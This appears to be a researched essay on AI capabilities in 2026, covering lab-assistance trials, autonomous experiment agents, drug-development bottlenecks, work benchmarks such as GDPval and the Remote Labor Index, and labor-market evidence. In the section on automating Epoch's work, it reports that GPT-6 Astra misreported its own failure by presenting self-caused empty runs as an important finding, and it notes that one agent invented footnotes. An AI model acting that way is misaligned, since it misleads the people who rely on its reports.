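Laboratory work requires practical skills that text may not convey well, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could help people with very little laboratory experience. Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked without instruction for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the leading models and the internet, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only.

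The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

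Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), so a very large benefit is unlikely.

Models had already outperformed experts on some benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. In the trial, they often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not notice such errors or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique.

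The trial measured how well models that are now more than a year old advised beginners, so it provides little evidence about what today's AI could do with a trained scientist or a robot. But it is a reason to doubt that a perfect score on ProtocolQA would mean success in the laboratory.

### AI that runs whole studies

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) notes that AI agents can already run machine learning experiments without people. In the most detailed 2026 example with physical equipment, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues gave a team of agents control of an experiment on diamond at a laboratory in Japan (*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*). The diamond contains defects whose quantum spins respond to microwave pulses, and the equipment reads that response using light.

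Some agents proposed questions, and another acted as principal investigator and judged them. Over about 30 hours, the investigator rejected 75 proposals because they were already solved, illogical, insignificant or impossible to test. The proposers kept returning to the same few ideas until a manager agent excluded those ideas. The investigator finally accepted a question about how many calibration measurements a physicist needs to predict the response to every sequence of up to *L* pulses of a certain type.

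The proposal had shown that 8*L*² + 6*L* + 1 measurements would be enough. The investigator proved that *L*² + 1 are necessary and sufficient, which reduces the number for three pulses from 91 to 10. The investigator then rejected the first experimental design because a simpler method would have predicted the same results. The second design used cases in which the two methods predicted different results.

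The first main run met all ten accuracy criteria, but two control checks failed. The signal had drifted during the morning and jumped around the time someone switched on the room lights. The agents declared the run inconclusive and changed the procedure without relaxing the criteria. In the final six-hour run, the main quantity was 40.0 ± 0.4, compared with 39.7 ± 1.3 under the new law and zero under the simpler methods.

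The agents rejected a result that appeared to confirm their own theory, which is good evidence that AI can interpret an experiment sensibly. They also chose the question, although within narrow limits. People had built the apparatus, set the safety limits and asked for a mathematically substantial question that suited the equipment. The experiment was easy to automate, because software could control the pulses and a full run took only hours. AI reviewers assessed the manuscript, but their assessment cannot replace other physicists' judgment of whether the law is useful.

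The examples from biology are less fully automated. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a robotic laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that identifies questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results with little human help. Google's Co-Scientist has proposed leukemia drugs that worked in cell cultures, but according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, human experts guided the work and decided which experiments to prioritize. The title of an article by Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes another way that people still help.

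A physical measurement is a valuable check because it doesn't depend on how convincing an AI sounds. But the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that a measurement cannot establish whether a finding is new or its proposed explanation is right. If a drug kills cancer cells in a dish, for example, someone still has to find out how it works and whether it would help a patient.

### Whether experiments or ideas set the pace

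The argument that experiments and institutions limit the speed of research is strongest for new medicines. Epoch AI cites a median of 28 years from the start of research on a new kind of drug target to the first clinical trials. Trials and approval then typically take another eight. If AI reduced the first stage to two years and left the second unchanged, the total would fall from about 36 years to ten, making the process 3.6 times as fast. Even if the first stage took no time, the process would be only 4.5 times as fast. In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI therefore expects few, if any, of the drugs approved by 2030 to have benefited from the AI tools of 2025.

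The opposing view is that enough cognitive labor would change which experiments people need. About half of the drug candidates that enter each of three trial phases fail, so only one in eight passes all three. If better predictions raised the success rate to 80% per phase, about half would pass all three, roughly four times the current share. Each candidate would need more trials on average because more would reach the later phases, so the same number of trials would produce about three times as many drugs, even if no trial were shorter.

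A team of malaria researchers struggled for years to determine the structure of a protein, until predictions from Google DeepMind's AlphaFold helped them see how it worked. AI could also design better equipment. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) argues that testing ideas is the main step AI agents have yet to automate, and that automated laboratories can make it faster and cheaper.

Better predictions require data, and in biology much of that data has to come from experiments. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, expensive and only partly informative. A million AI researchers could propose a million drugs in a day, but to learn which were safe over ten years, they would have to wait ten years or find a reliable substitute for waiting.

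Regulators add further delays because they have to review the evidence before a company can sell a new drug. Governments could shorten some procedures, and Epoch AI expects promising discoveries to create strong pressure to do so, but the decision would be political as well as scientific.

For medicine, the evidence favors the slower view at least until 2030. The diamond experiment suggests that the limits are much weaker where software controls the equipment and results arrive within hours. Karnofsky's definition of PASTA allows for both situations. AI could take over every human activity in research and still have to wait for cells to grow. PASTA would therefore not guarantee an explosion of progress in every field.

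Slow drug trials do not defeat his main argument, though, because the loop only requires research that makes AI better, cheaper or more plentiful. Much of that research is programming and computer experiments. It is physically limited by chips, factories and electricity, and Epoch AI projects that the largest AI models of 2030 will require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and gigawatts of power. If AI can find large enough savings on existing chips, or greatly speed up the construction of new factories and power plants, the loop could begin while people still did most laboratory biology. AI would then be transforming technology without meeting the definition of PASTA.

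## Work tasks and the automation of jobs

OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. In September 2025 it published GDPval, a benchmark for such work. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that OpenAI researcher Tejal Patwardhan described the benchmark as a key way to measure progress towards AGI. AI matched professionals on GDPval within three months, but a year later the US labor market showed little sign of mass replacement.

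### How GDPval compares AI with professionals

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP. An occupation counted as digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with important and frequent tasks given more weight. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations, which include film editors, real estate brokers and social workers, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

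Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which is which. They choose the better one or declare a tie, and a comparison takes over an hour. Experts agree with each other only 71% of the time, and the AI's style sometimes reveals which work is its own. For example, Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

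The usual score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score, 47.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 71%, and its Pro version scored 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

A score of 50% falls slightly short of parity because ties count in the AI's favor. GPT-5.2 won 50% of comparisons, tied 21% and lost 29%, for a score of 71%. With the same share of ties, an AI exactly as good as the professionals would win 39.5% and score 60.5%, so GPT-5.2 had passed this stricter threshold for parity too.

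Mercor's *The GDPval leaderboard* now shows a top score of 79.9% on the public tasks, though Mercor's scores may not be comparable with OpenAI's own. Developers have largely moved on to harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) think it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP, because they expect early AI revenue to come from a few fields such as chip design and finance. The best model scores 12% on their alternative.

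### Why parity on tasks saves less work than it seems to

GPT-5 produced its GDPval work about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but someone still had to check it. Suppose a professional lets the AI try once, reviews the result and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the AI's time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the chance that the AI's work is good enough, and *H* is the time the professional needs to do the task alone. For GPT-5, Patwardhan and colleagues put these at about 4.5 minutes, 109 minutes, 39% and 404 minutes. The expected total time is 360 minutes, which makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast as when working alone. If the AI's work were always good enough, the professional would still be only 3.6 times as fast, because nearly all the remaining time would be spent on review.

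The tasks also leave out much of what makes a job difficult. The instructions contain everything the AI needs, and it has one attempt, with no colleagues to consult. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their usual length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A win rate counts all losses equally, but experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic, meaning they would do serious harm in real use, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis. A social worker's employer would care far more about these failures than about average performance.

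### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published a month after GDPval, reported much lower scores. Its benchmark has 240 finished projects, most bought from freelancers on Upwork. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects for which most evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

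The best agent at launch had an automation rate of 2.5%. Evaluators found that 46% of the AI work was of poor quality and 36% had missing parts. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had raised the best rate to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI (2026) gives 16.1%. Part of the increase came from a better setup. Agents now have up to 24 hours instead of one, more professional software, and a second agent that criticizes the work before they submit it. The models have improved as well, since Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with much the same setup, though on a larger budget. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

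Brand and Burnham compare both benchmarks with APEX-Agents, on which agents have to find what they need among many irrelevant files.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models |
| Origin of the tasks | Written by professionals | Written by professionals, then made harder for AI | Projects that freelancers had completed |
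| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The scores are not directly comparable, since an AI grades APEX-Agents against a list of required facts. Still, task length does not explain the differences. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but a much lower score than GDPval, and the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects get longer. A time horizon would therefore be of little use for predicting which freelance projects an AI can do.

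The kind of work matters more. The Remote Labor Index leans towards multimedia because it leaves out projects that evaluators could not easily judge in a web browser, such as back-end programming. Agents are poor at inspecting a drawing or 3D model and correcting it. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. An automated judge is likely to miss this failure because it would have to open and examine the model. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%.

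The Remote Labor Index understates what AI can do in fields such as programming, and GDPval overstates how much of an ordinary job AI could take over. Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects would not show that AI can work in a team or deal directly with clients, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded such work.

### A researcher tries to automate his own job

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a less formal test. In February, the researcher Anson Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI agents to do each of three tasks from his work. He then forecast when an agent would do each one well enough for him to use the result.

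| Task | What went wrong | Chance by the end of 2026 | Date of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model | The site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong and features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of feedback | So many small errors remained that Ho would rather have started again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
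| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch AI's website | One agent could not copy the text properly, and another invented the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The last task is tedious and takes Ho about two hours. He thought the website would take a person several days, but he expected AI to complete it first. He could extrapolate METR's time horizons for software, but METR had found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to use a computer visually.

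Ho does not expect to lose his job when AI can do all three tasks, because he did not choose the hardest parts of his work and would spend the time saved on whatever AI still did badly. For example, if AI could prepare good questions for a podcast, he would contribute by asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He expects agents to do large parts of his current job between 2027 and 2029, and to replace him a handful of years later. He argues that forecasters who reduce a job to a few tasks will predict its automation too early, because people often discover the remaining obstacles only after removing the known ones.

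Nobody has reported an AI completing any of the three to Ho's standard. Epoch AI's follow-up used new tasks, so it does not directly resolve his forecasts, but some tasks were similar. Six models each made one attempt at 11 tasks, including short research reports and interactive data tools (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee.

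Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. If a person had submitted any of this work, it would have been rejected or sent back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those newer models also fell short of the standard for employees.

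An AI that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to automating the work, since the remaining requirements may be the hardest. Progress could also look sudden. If a task had 20 independent requirements and an AI met each one 95% of the time, it would meet all of them in only 36% of attempts. At 99% each, it would meet all of them in 82%. Epoch AI's staff have already partly automated one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one at the first attempt.

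### What the labor market shows

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The monthly payroll estimate has a margin of error of more than 100,000, so this fall alone is not evidence of a real decline, although hiring had stalled.

Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with a normal nationwide total of more than a million. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above trend. Neither figure measures AI's full effect. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the layoff count doesn't include jobs that companies stop filling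 because of AI.

These figures rule out some claims about deployment. If AI had already replaced a large share of office workers and they had not found other jobs, unemployment would be far above 4%. Metaculus forecasters expect employment to fall by about a third within five years of AGI, and a fall that large would be unmistakable.

Low unemployment is much weaker evidence of what AI can do. Employers may not have adopted a capable system yet, or may use it to produce more with the same staff. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. Job losses would be ambiguous too, since a recession can cause them without any improvement in AI.

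AI can also affect employment without doing a whole job. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in graphic design, even though agents fail at most of the Remote Labor Index's projects and struggled with Epoch AI's design tasks. If AI does a third of the work on each project, a studio with a fixed amount of work needs fewer designers.

Ho considered GDPval a disappointing early indicator because AI had passed it while AI's economic effects remained muted. That verdict was hasty because it came in February 2026, only about two months after GPT-5.2. Patwardhan and colleagues had designed GDPval to measure ability ahead of adoption, which they expected could take years. The evidence from December is somewhat stronger because employers have now had a year to respond, but a year is still short compared with the decades that electrification took.

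### The case that AGI is not a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no level of capability will set off sudden economic effects. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose success was obvious at once. If a company announced AGI tomorrow, businesses would still not know how to reorganize and governments would not know which rules to change.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan debate how long it must take for a capable model to become a useful one. Narayanan expects AI to learn to handle unusual cases mainly by doing real tasks inside real organizations, which takes time and exposes customers to its mistakes. Progress will be slower where mistakes do more harm. An agent that buys the wrong thing costs its user money, while a bad research summary wastes a few minutes.

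Narayanan also regards a job as a bundle of tasks that changes when AI takes over some of them, and Ho expects his own job to change in this way. The same applies to running a company. Once every company has good AI advice, having it is no longer an advantage, so the standard for success rises. Narayanan therefore expects drastic changes, but over decades.

A definition of AGI can avoid these difficulties by leaving jobs out. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI if the term means matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He acknowledges that this excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. This definition is easier to test than OpenAI's, but meeting it would be weaker evidence about employment.

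In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organizations change, and they see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient now, which can be done without knowing when AGI will arrive.

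The past year fits this position well. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that the best models still performed below the standard of an ordinary employee in Epoch AI's tests. But the same pattern would appear if AI's progress on open-ended work were only a year or two behind.

### AI that could replace a remote worker outright

Much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from fitting a new technology into old ways of working. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the machines and the work. An AI that could do everything a remote employee does would require much less rearranging. A company could give it an email account, a manager and access to the usual documents, and it could learn the job by asking questions. It could also do much of the technical work needed to connect to the company's systems.

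Such an AI would also weaken the argument that displaced workers can change jobs. Mazeika and colleagues point out that people replaced by calculators could retrain because calculators could not do their new jobs. An AI able to automate all current remote work would probably have general skills, and could take on new remote jobs as they appeared. Workers can move to tasks that AI does badly only while enough of those tasks remain.

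This reply is convincing about the cost of reorganizing offices, but less so about licensing, legal liability and customers' preference for dealing with a person, which better AI doesn't remove. It also assumes that the complete worker arrives before companies have gradually adapted to weaker systems. Epoch AI's follow-up came close to testing a replacement worker by giving the models roughly what a new employee would get, and they were not good enough.

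Cotra disagrees with Narayanan about timing. She accepts that replacing every job could take a long time, because the most cautious and heavily regulated professions would hold out, but she is concerned with how soon the first explosive consequences could appear. AI companies might use their best systems mostly for their own research and then release one far more general than anyone outside had seen. In that case, employment figures could look normal until shortly before the change, so low unemployment in 2026 is weak evidence for either view.

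Narayanan said his views would change substantially if AI companies were letting AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. In August, OpenAI's research agents were still doing very little high-level planning. He would also find it "super convincing" if an agent could reliably do something like plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. Cotra judged in August that AI could not yet do this.
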